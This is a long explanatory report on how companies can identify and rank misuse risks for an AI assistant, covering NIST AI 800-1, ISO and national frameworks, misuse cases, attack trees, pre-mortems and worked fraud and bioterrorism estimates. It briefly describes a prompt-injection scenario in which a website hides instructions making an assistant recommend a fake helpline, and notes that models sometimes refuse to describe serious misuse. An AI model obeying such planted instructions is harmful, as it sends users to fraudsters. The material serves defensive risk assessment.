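This analysis makes some frightening requests less worrying than they seem. Someone will certainly ask the assistant how to make a nerve agent, so the request is foreseeable. But a realistic path to an attack also requires materials, equipment and skill, and an answer that adds something to what the person could find elsewhere. The analysis can also make a mundane ability more worrying. The time it takes to talk people out of their money now limits fraudsters, and an assistant that could hold hundreds of plausible conversations with victims at once would remove that limit.

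Developers can abuse the idea of realism too, because a company that wants to release a model can nearly always name one more obstacle an attacker would have to overcome. The institute recommends that developers base scenarios on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and acknowledge where they are uncertain. Reviewers should hold the obstacles to the same standard and ask for evidence that each one stops people.

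### Why realism is hard to test

The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists seven difficulties in managing misuse. Four are familiar: models have many uses, their abilities are hard to predict, harm depends on more than the model, and safeguards are often brittle. The institute adds that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in the real world.

The other three difficulties concern evidence. Developers may not be able to reproduce an attacker's time, resources and specialist knowledge, and a faithful simulation might be dangerous or unethical because it could mean making a volatile substance or harming real people. Results may not carry over from one task to another, even when the tasks look similar. Early tests can suggest a danger that more rigorous tests do not confirm. Expertise is also scarce for some risks, partly because people who understand biological weapons guard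 that knowledge closely.

These problems make each other worse. When a realistic test would hurt someone, testers need a substitute task, and success at the substitute may be weak evidence of success at the real task. The company behind the example assistant can count how many usable bank messages its red team obtains, but it cannot send them to unsuspecting pensioners to see how many give up their passwords.

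### What critics wanted and what changed

NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. In *Why the NIST AISI Guidance on Managing Misuse Risk Could Benefit*, Bethany Abbate and Paul Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, welcomed the draft as an important first step that needed refinement.

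One complaint was that the draft was too narrow. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US technology think tank ITIF, recommended distinguishing predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. It also recommended that the guidelines cover multi-agent systems, in which misuse can spread from one AI agent to the next, and include a way to report incidents. The second draft includes incident reporting, but its objectives do not address multi-agent systems, and it still covers only deliberate misuse.

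There is a reasonable case for that restriction. Malicious and confused users call for different tests, because only someone who wants to do harm will look for a way around each safeguard. But a company could follow AI 800-1 fully and never ask what happens when people trust its chatbot too much. The institute refers developers to NIST's general framework for guidance on other risks.

Other critics thought the draft paid too little attention to the settings in which people use models. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, wanted subject experts on red teams, tests in realistic deployment settings, and more help for companies that build on someone else's model, since the original developer's assessment may not apply to their products. The second draft includes all three in some form. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that draft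 added material for companies across the supply chain, put more emphasis on marginal risk, and gained appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

The guidelines remain weak on social context. They describe society mostly as a set of defences and give the people who would be harmed little part in writing the scenarios. Those people can report misuse after release, but the institute does not suggest consulting them beforehand, although NIST's general framework does. Someone who has been targeted with fake sexual images may well know things about how such images spread that a weapons expert or a software engineer does not.

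The burden on small developers was another concern. Few start-ups can afford a well-resourced red team, outside experts and continuous monitoring, and developers who release models for download have little control over them afterwards. NIST revised the guidelines so that developers of open models could apply them proportionately. The second draft also allows practice to vary with a developer's size, and suggests running cheap automated tests first and expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. Developers can share scenarios to save each other work. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Still, the draft does not specify which practices a small developer could safely drop, so it is unclear whether a one-page misuse assessment would be proportionate or inadequate.

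In its response to the first draft, the think tank IAPS proposed reordering the objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft keeps seven objectives and relates them to the stages of a model's life in a diagram.

### Still a draft

NIST does not appear to have finalised AI 800-1. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still lists NIST as processing them. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a NIST page on a related security project, calls AI 800-1 a draft. The page was updated in October 2026, but that line may date from 2025. The guidelines cite an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked five days after the second draft came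 out.

NIST is still working on the subject. In November 2026 it asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a model improves people's performance. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Companies can use AI 800-1 in the meantime, but they should cite it as the second draft.

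### International standards and two national guides

Three ISO/IEC standards on AI bear on misuse. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts general risk management guidance to AI and leaves organisations to identify their own risks. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for AI work. Organisations must assess how a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals and society. Adopting the standard is voluntary, but an organisation must meet its requirements to be certified. The certificate covers the management system, so it does not show that any particular chatbot resists misuse. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on carrying out and recording assessments of these effects on individuals and society, including those from unintended uses.

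Two Japanese ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and have since revised them. Under the guidelines, developers, providers and business users should all try to prevent harm from uses that depart from a system's original purpose, within the limits of their control. That limit suits the example assistant, whose maker can remove a tool or close an account but cannot retrain the model it bought. The guidelines also call for developers of the most advanced systems to follow the G7's agreed principles, which include testing before release and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards.

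Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) emphasizes disclosure more. It encourages developers to publish a model's intended use, known risks, safety measures and test results, somewhat like a food label, and promotes independent testing. These labels help businesses choose a model and use it properly but do little to stop fraudsters. For AI-made fakes, the framework relies mainly on technical methods of showing where content came from. Singapore issued a separate framework for AI agents in January 2026.

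| Framework | Binding? | Deliberate misuse covered? | Unintended use covered? | Testing asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | No | Only as part of use "beyond intended use" | Yes, in the same phrase | Before release and regularly afterwards, in conditions like real use |
| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | No | Yes | Yes, including over-reliance | Red-teaming and field tests |
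| NIST AI 800-1 (second draft, 2025) | No | Yes, if it threatens public safety or national security | No | Tests of the model's abilities and red-teaming of its safeguards |
| Berkeley profile (version 1.1, 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | Red-teaming |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | No | If the organisation identifies it as a risk | If the organisation identifies it as a risk | No particular test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Only for certification | Yes, as foreseeable misuse | Yes, as foreseeable misuse | Checks against criteria the organisation sets |
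| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | No | Yes, as foreseeable misuse | Yes | No particular test |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | No | Yes, within each business's control | Yes, within each business's control | Testing before release for the most advanced systems |
| Singapore's generative AI framework (2024) | No | Partly, mainly AI-made fakes | Partly, through published uses and limits | Standard tests, red-teaming and independent testing |
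| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Disputed | Yes | Tests for the intended purpose; none specified for misuse |

None of these frameworks sets a pass mark like the 85 percent for cigarette lighters. NIST expects each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and the ISO/IEC standards also let each organisation set its own criteria. Two companies could therefore follow the same framework, find the same weakness and reach opposite decisions about release. An outsider can judge those decisions only if each company set its limit before it saw the results.

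## Drawing up a list of misuse scenarios

The frameworks name broad dangers, such as fraud or help with weapons, and leave each company to list the specific misuse scenarios for its own product. Seven methods can produce such a list, and they overlap enough that a small company can skip some. Two suit almost any product: reading about how people have already misused similar systems, and going through the product's features one by one to ask how someone could use each to harm others.

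### Reading the record of similar models

The first practice in NIST's AI 800-1, Practice 1.1, is a forecast. Before building a model, the developer looks for proxy models, which are existing models similar enough to the planned one to help predict its abilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting with proxies that are widely used and that researchers have studied. The developer collects evidence on how often the proxies have been misused, how useful they are for harmful tasks in the real world, and how well their safeguards have worked. Less similar models can also help. If a weaker model already poses a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new one.

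The developer then records which proxies it used and how it expects the new model to differ. If the forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger safeguards, the institute suggests measuring the model's abilities more often during training. It also suggests letting experts experiment freely with unfinished versions.

The company behind the example assistant does not train a model, so its proxies are other public assistants with search and image tools. It can read the model developer's documents, public databases of AI incidents, and developers' reports on accounts they have closed. One person could draft a useful first list in a few days, and each entry would come with evidence that somebody has misused an AI system in that way.

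A list drawn only from published incidents omits misuse that nobody noticed or that went unpublished. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews from 2025 and early 2026 in which former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said they had begun using AI years earlier. A developer that waited for published cases would have been late to test for this. Unintended use is probably even less likely to be recorded, because someone who stays at home with chest pain on a chatbot's advice has little reason to report an AI incident.

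### Writing threat profiles

Under Practice 1.2, the developer turns its forecast into a list of threat profiles before training starts. Each profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's abilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a government would make different use of an automated search for software flaws. The developer should also explain how it chose the profiles, why it thinks they cover enough, and how it will add new ones.

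Misuse scenarios often describe the actor in little detail. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and the time they are willing to spend. Developers would settle these before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise, a company whose testers failed to misuse a model could decide afterwards that those testers were as capable as the criminals it was worried about.

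Zhang had weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but the attributes also apply to fraud. Filling them in requires someone who knows how the crime works, so writing threat profiles takes more effort than reading incident reports.

AI 800-1's threat profiles leave out people who mean well. Chin points out that the term "threat modeling" implies a hostile actor, which some AI risks lack. Chin proposes instead tracing a path from a hazard to an event to its consequences. For the person with chest pain, the hazard is an assistant that writes confidently about symptoms, the event is a decision not to call a doctor, and the consequence is an untreated heart attack.

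### Turning each use into a misuse

Software engineers have long planned systems by writing use cases, short descriptions of a complete interaction, such as withdrawing cash from an ATM. Around 2000, two pairs of researchers adapted use cases to describe what a system's owners do not want to happen.

McDermott and Fox's *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* defines an abuse case as a complete interaction that harms the system, a participant, or another stakeholder. The interaction is complete only when there is actual harm. An intruder learning a secret key is not yet an abuse case, but it becomes one if the intruder posts the key on a public website. AI companies' lists can easily fill up with things a model should not say, so it is a good discipline to count a forbidden answer as a scenario only when the author can explain who uses it and who gets hurt.

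McDermott and Fox's procedure starts with the system's normal users. The team adds a separate malicious counterpart for each user who might turn hostile, then adds outsiders. It describes each hostile actor's resources, skills and long-term objectives, names the harmful interactions, and fills in details as the design becomes firmer. Finally, it checks whether the list has become too long or too detailed and asks users and customers what is missing. McDermott and Fox thought unlikely cases could clutter a list but urged caution in discarding them.

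In Sindre and Opdahl's *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, a misuse case is a function that the system should not allow. They too start with ordinary uses, because "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse." The team then adds likely threats and checks which ordinary functions each one relies on. The template has spaces for the usual course of events, the assumptions behind it, the points where someone could prevent or detect the misuse, the worst outcome, and who stands to lose what. The assumptions are especially useful because the misuse fails if any of them stops being true. Sindre and Opdahl advise against choosing countermeasures this early, because that would mean making design decisions before the team understands the problem.

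The same form can describe unintended use, because Sindre and Opdahl's profile of the misuser allows for accidents. *Misuse Cases*, an article on the technique, extends the term to safety engineers' lists of the ways a system's known functions might fail, and suggests "failure cases" as another name.

Misuse cases can go wrong when a team writes them without considering its own product. Dashti and Radomirović (2018), in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, call these "orphan" misuse cases. They imagine a political party's website that refuses to register the same email address twice. An outsider can enter a public figure's address, get an error message and infer that this person has an account. A team would find this problem by thinking through the registration feature. Copying "command injection" from a list of common attacks would identify a threat to a great many websites but teach the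 team nothing about this one. "Jailbreaking" and "misinformation" would be similarly generic entries for an AI product.

Safeguards can create new misuses. In another of Dashti and Radomirović's examples, a news site has its reporters approve readers' comments to keep out trolls, which allows a reporter to silence critics. The team therefore has to go through the list again after choosing safeguards.

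There is some evidence that the method is practical. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a thesis based on workshops and interviews with a software development team, found that the method was easy to learn and use and gave good results. *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2008) reviewed further evaluations of where the technique is applicable. But a team's satisfaction is a poor guide to how many real misuses it foresaw. A company can measure that by dating its list and counting, a year later, how many of the misuses it detected were on the list. Even that count would overstate the list's coverage, because a company is more likely to detect misuses it was already looking for.

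Writing misuse cases takes little more than a few meetings if the product's features are already written down. Misuse cases work less well for a feature as broad as "help with writing", which may need hundreds of entries or a single very vague one.

### Starting from what the attacker wants

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and branches into ways to achieve it. The team divides each branch into smaller steps until it reaches steps that someone could test or block. At some points the attacker needs to complete only one of the branches, and at others all of them.

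Suppose a fraudster wants to get money by posing as somebody's grandchild. The fraudster has to know something about the family, tell a believable story and receive the money. The example assistant's writing tool could obviously help with the story, but the tree shows that web search could also help with the family details, which a team thinking only about writing might have missed.

McDermott and Fox used a related tree with the system at the top and the parts that an attacker wants to reach at the bottom, so that each path is a different route. Van Lamsweerde, in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, started from the system's goals and looked for malicious obstacles to them. One goal of the example assistant is to give accurate answers from the web. Even without an account, a website owner could obstruct this goal by hiding instructions in a page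 for the assistant to read.

Published catalogues can save time. MIT's AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,700 risks from the literature, according to Zhang, and MITRE ATT&CK catalogues attackers' methods in cybersecurity. Zhang warns that catalogues like ATT&CK describe behaviour that people have already observed. Catalogues are better for checking a finished list than for starting one, since a team that begins with 1,700 generic risks will probably produce a lot of orphans. Attack trees also become large quickly, and they leave out unintended use because a confused user has no harmful goal to put at the top.

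### Asking experts and the people who could be harmed

A workshop can bring in knowledge that a company lacks, but participants from different fields may spend much of the day explaining the basics to each other. The Federation of American Scientists tried to avoid this at an event on AI and cybersecurity by giving participants three papers in advance (FAS, 2026). The first covered the current state of the subject and what the two fields could learn from each other.

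The company behind the example assistant could send participants a page on what the assistant does and a draft list of scenarios. It might invite a bank's fraud investigator, a nurse from a telephone advice line and a teacher who deals with bullying. It should also invite people who could be harmed, such as pensioners, teenagers, and women whose former partners have stalked them. The company should pay this second group and give them their own session, and the organisers should not press anyone to describe what happened to them. A pensioner may know that people who have lost money to a fraudster are often too ashamed to tell their children, which suggests that the company's complaints form may miss such cases.

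Two groups taking turns may produce more detailed scenarios than an open discussion. In *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements*, Alexander suggests analysing use and misuse in a game-like sequence to uncover increasingly detailed threats. One group could describe an ordinary use, the other could describe how to abuse it, and the first could respond.

Workshops take a lot of other people's time, and their results depend heavily on who attends, because experts tend to emphasise the dangers in their own field. A company that invites three biologists and no teachers will probably get a long list of biological threats and very little about schools.

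### Assuming that the disaster has happened

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that a disaster has already happened and works backwards to its causes. The team doesn't have to argue about whether the disaster could happen, and its members find it easier to mention the company's own mistakes, which rarely appear in an attack tree.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, applies the pre-mortem method to terrorism with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors ask how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major AI-enabled attack of this kind. They present two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions.

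In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper told Pazzanese (2026) that the authors took their threshold for a major event from laws on advanced AI. The figures for casualties and damage are the same as in California's SB 53. Casper expects the event to involve either a poorly safeguarded model that its developer still controls or a model that anyone can download. The authors hope to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion about preventing the next one.

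The predictions are falsifiable, which is a strength, since most scenarios are too vague to be shown wrong later. But nobody can check these predictions until an attack happens, and one attack would be a small sample.

In a pre-mortem, the choice of disaster determines which causes the team will look for. In a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Juelich urged AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Juelich reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid from four leading chatbots. A pre-mortem on chemical weapons would not have helped a team much in foreseeing that kind of misuse.

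A smaller company can hold a pre-mortem in an afternoon. The team behind the example assistant might imagine a newspaper report about a pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudster who used the product. Working backwards from that story, someone may realise that two earlier victims could have written to the company at an address that no one reads.

### Asking a language model for scenarios

A company can also give a language model a description of its product, users and tools and ask for misuse scenarios. This costs very little, and the model can produce hundreds of candidates in an hour. The model is particularly useful for filling gaps, for example when asked how each feature might harm a child, and for playing the hostile side in Alexander's game.

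A model asked for misuse scenarios will usually produce an unmanageably long list. Many candidates will be the same scenario under different names, and others will be so general that they could apply to any chatbot. The model may also refuse to describe serious misuse, so the list may be weakest on the most harmful scenarios. The team should therefore look for evidence for each candidate and remove duplicates. It should also keep the prompts and the rejected candidates so that a reviewer can check what it left out. It should ask the model only for an outline of each misuse, because a file of detailed criminal plans would be a target for theft.

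### A list for the example assistant

The company might finish with the ten scenarios below. The first six are deliberate misuse and the other four are unintended use.

| Scenario | Feature involved | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster writes messages in a bank's name | Writing | The bank's customers |
| A fraudster poses as a relative who needs money | Writing, search, images | Older people and their families |
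| A pupil asks for a nude version of a classmate's photograph | Images | The classmate |
| A violent former partner looks for someone's new address | Search | The person who moved |
| A shopper edits a photograph to make goods look broken and claims a refund | Images | Small shops |
| A website owner hides instructions in a page to make the assistant recommend a fake helpline | Search | Users who ring the number |
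| Someone with chest pain asks whether to see a doctor | Everyday questions | The user |
| A lonely teenager in a crisis confides only in the assistant | Everyday questions | The user |
| An employer pastes in job applications and asks for a ranking | Writing | The applicants |
| A travel agent passes on visa rules without making the check that the instructions require | Search | The agency's customers |

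A one-line description is enough for discussing a scenario, but not for designing or testing against it. The second entry might look like this in full, using parts of the templates by Sindre and Opdahl and by McDermott and Fox.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A small group with good powers of persuasion, little technical skill and plenty of time, which wants a steady income from many victims |
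| People at risk | Anyone who would pay quickly to help a family member, especially older people who live alone, and the relative whose name the group uses |
| Ordinary uses involved | Writing a personal message, translating it, searching public pages, editing a picture |
| Course of events | The group contacts someone as a relative in trouble, asks for money urgently and answers doubts until the person pays or breaks off contact |
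| What the assistant contributes | Fluent messages in many languages, quick replies and perhaps family details from public pages |
| What the group needs from elsewhere | A way to contact victims and a way to receive the money |
| Assumptions | The victim does not check with the real relative, and the requests look like those of an honest family |
| Chances to stop it | The company may notice a pattern across conversations, the bank may question the payment, and the victim may ring the relative on a known number |
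| Worst outcome | The victim loses their savings and stops trusting genuine calls from the family |
| Evidence | Fraudsters used this trick before language models existed; the company does not know how often they now use assistants for it |
| Review | When the assistant gains a voice or can send messages itself, or when a victim, bank or police force reports a case |

The entry leaves out the wording of the messages and the choice of victims. Designers can decide on safeguards without those details, which testers can work out under supervision.

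### Judging whether a list is good enough

A reviewer can start with the company's own lists of who might misuse the assistant, which groups of people it could harm, and which tools it has. Each item should appear in at least one scenario, or the company should be able to explain why it does not. The actors in the ten scenarios above include strangers, acquaintances, professional users and a website owner who is not a user. But none of the scenarios involves an employee of the company misusing customers' conversations, or someone using a program to send thousands of requests, so a reviewer should ask about both.

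Checking the list against Chin's dimensions of risk can expose less obvious gaps. These dimensions include whether the harm spreads to people outside the transaction, whether it arises from several AI systems interacting, and whether it follows from an earlier effect. For example, all ten scenarios involve a single assistant, although its user could easily be another company's AI agent.

The company should also keep a list of the scenarios it left out. It might exclude imitating a relative's voice because the assistant produces only text and pictures, and reconsider that before adding speech. It might leave the detailed analysis of nerve agents to the model's developer, which probably has better evidence and access to experts. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) supports this division by assigning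 each task to organisations that have the information or ability to do it, or much more of either than others in the supply chain. The company would still have to read the developer's findings, and reconsider the exclusion if those findings changed or if it added a tool that the developer had not considered.

A ban in the terms of service is not a good reason to leave a misuse scenario off the list, because people can ignore the ban. Difficulty in testing is not a good reason either, because Barrett and colleagues recommend tracking important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. Low likelihood may be a good reason, but the company should state its evidence and record what would change its mind.

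### The objection that nobody can make such a list

A general-purpose model has more possible uses than any team could list. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central limitation of risk analysis is that analysts cannot identify every possible large-scale harm, so they cannot assign probabilities to many of them. People also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. Several of the methods above depend on past cases, so using more of these methods may not help much.

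One reply is to use categories that leave nothing out. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts events that kill almost everyone into five categories, according to whether the killing was intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI, or was unintended. Every such event fits somewhere, so the scheme is logically sound, but knowing that an individual will be responsible for some future misuse gives a developer almost no help in deciding what to test.

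Carpenter and colleagues prefer to generate and refine scenarios systematically, and to have insurance-style analysts estimate how likely and how damaging each would be. They are not trying to predict the future. Their process could help people consider a wider range of harms, but it cannot show how many they have missed.

As with the identity thief and the recruitment tool, the company behind a product like the example assistant does not need to guess the exact trick. A fraudster who poses as a grandchild today and a landlord next year still needs a believable story and a payment, so safeguards aimed at those steps may work against both. The company also has to consider only what its own users could do with its own tools, which is far less than everything the underlying model could do.

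The objection does succeed against any company that treats its list as complete. A misuse may be missing because nobody thought of it, so the company cannot cite its absence as evidence that the product is safe. The company needs safeguards that do not depend on the list, such as limits on how much one account can do and a monitored address for complaints.

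## Estimating which scenarios matter most

A small company cannot design and test against ten misuse scenarios at once, so it must choose which to address first. The usual method is to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do, then start with those where the combination is worst. The company behind the example assistant could roughly rate all ten in an afternoon, then do detailed calculations only for the scenarios near the top and those its staff disagree about.

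### What goes into an estimate

Under Practice 1.3 of AI 800-1, developers estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm in each threat profile. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests giving these estimates in both numbers and words if possible, and lists factors developers should consider.

Some of these factors also determine whether a scenario is realistic: the tools malicious people already have, their motives and resources, and barriers such as limited access to physical materials. Developers should also consider how many such people exist and what the new model adds for them. It might let them act more often or on a larger scale, cut their costs, or improve their results. The estimate should change when the barriers do. For example, if banks began to delay large payments to new recipients, the company should lower its estimate for bank fraud, even though the assistant had not changed.

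AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* points out that a developer who ignores attackers' incentives could underestimate the likelihood of misuse, while one who ignores societal barriers could overestimate its impact. Engineers may know little about either, so CDT, in its comments on the second draft, urged NIST to recommend involving social scientists, who are better placed to study how attackers behave, and independent experts, who have no strong interest in the result.

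Developers should also say where they are uncertain and which inputs affect the result most. Where they can, they should record how their earlier predictions compared with the real effects of proxy models. A reviewer should ask for that comparison first, because it is the best evidence of whether the developer's estimates can be trusted.

### Sorting the list with a grid

The simplest tool is a grid of severity against likelihood. The company might place its ten scenarios as follows. The placements are invented, and severity means the harm to a single victim.

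| Severity | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | A violent former partner finds an address | A pupil gets a nude image of a classmate; a lonely teenager in a crisis confides only in the assistant | Someone with chest pain stays at home |
| Serious | A website owner plants a fake helpline | A fraudster poses as a bank; a fraudster poses as a relative | An employer ranks job applicants |
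| Limited | None | A travel agent passes on wrong visa rules | A shopper fakes damage to get a refund |

The company would start at the top right of the grid and work towards the bottom left. The chest pain scenario comes first, and a company that thought only about criminals would have missed it. But the law can override this order. The EU bans non-consensual sexual images, so the company has to guard against the pupil's request wherever it falls on the grid.

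A grid can also hide important choices about units and the width of the bands. "Likely" means little without a unit, such as per conversation or per day. If the assistant handles a million conversations a day, something that happens in one conversation in a million happens about once a day. If "serious" covers losses from €500 to €50,000, the losses in two scenarios in the same cell may differ a hundredfold.

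*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer grid by Wisakanto and colleagues, which has ten levels. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood is divided into bands with stated odds. To choose a band, the user multiplies the probability that a model has a capability, the probability that someone then misuses it, and the probability that harm results. Canada's federal government instead uses a questionnaire, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, to place each automated decision system on one of four levels, according to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026).

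### Calculating marginal risk

Neither kind of grid separates the harm that a product adds from the harm that would happen anyway. For a crime that many people attempt many times, the company can calculate this marginal risk directly:

Marginal risk = (actors × attempts × success rate × loss) with the model − (actors × attempts × success rate × loss) without it

The table applies the formula to fraudulent bank messages. All the figures are invented.

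| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 500 | 500 |
| Messages each sends in a month | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of messages that succeed | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Loss per success | €800 | €800 |
| Total loss in a month | €400,000 | €1,440,000 |

The marginal risk is the difference, €1,040,000 a month. Most of it comes from volume. Tripling the number of messages would alone add €800,000, while making them more convincing would alone add €80,000. The company therefore has more to gain from preventing bulk use than from making the messages less persuasive.

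Halving one input at a time shows which guesses matter most.

| Input halved | Marginal risk in a month |
|---|---|
| None | €1,040,000 |
| Loss per success, in both columns | €520,000 |
| Offenders, in both columns | €520,000 |
| Messages sent with the assistant | €320,000 |
| Success rate with the assistant | €320,000 |
| Messages sent without the assistant | €1,240,000 |

An error that affects both columns changes the result by the same percentage. An error in the "with" column alone changes the result by a larger percentage, because the €400,000 to subtract stays the same. The company should therefore spend its research time on what offenders do with the assistant. Trials that compare people's performance with and without a model can supply some of these inputs.

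The calculation also assumes that all 500 offenders use the assistant. If only 100 do, the marginal risk falls to €208,000. The company can roughly estimate the number from the accounts it closes for fraud, although this count omits offenders it hasn't detected.

The company can compare fraud with false refund claims by the euros lost, but it can't compare either with a nude image of a classmate or an untreated heart attack that way. It could assign those harms a value in euros, but the ranking would then depend mostly on the values it chose. It is more honest to rank only financial harms in euros and to decide openly how they compare with injury and humiliation.

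### Two models of misuse risk from 2025

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The modeling starts from a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. One of the nine is ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. In the baseline for small and medium-sized companies, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year.

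The researchers then asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. The experts covered only this ransomware scenario because the work takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different specialists. Each estimate included a range as well as a best guess, and a computer drew values from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total.

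With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. They fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that the decreases were partly an artefact, because the simulated specialists often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario, so a company should not assume that volume will be the main factor, as it is in the bank fraud example. The researchers also assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders did not adapt, so their totals are estimates of losses without effective safeguards.

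Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the non-profit GovAI, modelled a much rarer event: an individual or very small group causing an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model has six inputs:

- how many people have a relevant background
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would still be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
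- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti took the inputs from past attacks, comparable events, interviews and a forecasting survey. In the scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them produce a satisfactory attack plan. Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. In their median estimates, the yearly chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

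### Whether such numbers are worth having

Multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks more precise than it is. Righetti's 90 percent range for yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. For ransomware against smaller companies, the equivalent range from the simulated specialists is about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year, and human experts expected far larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. One expert estimated a factor with AI at only a third of its baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. Righetti also notes that two researchers, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models of nuclear terrorism but came to vastly different conclusions.

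People can check an estimate that is stated as a number. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly losses show no such increase, the modellers know they have something to review. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly" would be consistent with almost any outcome. Numbers also reveal disagreement, since two reviewers who both call the fraud risk "high" may have very different numbers of messages in mind.

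This reply works well for fraud, where cases are frequent enough to count, but much less well for rare disasters. If the chance of an epidemic attack is 1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without one is 90 percent. If it is 0.15 percent a year, that chance is 98.5 percent. Ten years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence for one of Righetti's two figures over the other. Researchers can try to check the inputs instead, such as how much a model improves a novice's laboratory work. But experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill make credible baselines hard to set.

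For most companies, round numbers with ranges are useful. The company behind the example assistant could recalculate its ranking with the highest and lowest plausible inputs. If bank fraud stays above refund claims in every case, the exact total doesn't matter. If the order changes, the inputs that changed it are worth researching.

### How much risk to accept

After ranking its risks, a company still needs a way to decide when a risk is low enough. Safety regulation often divides risks into three zones, and Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* applies these zones to AI. Some risks are intolerable, and others are so small that the costs of further regulation would far exceed its benefits. In between, a company may accept a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the costs of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate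 to the benefits.

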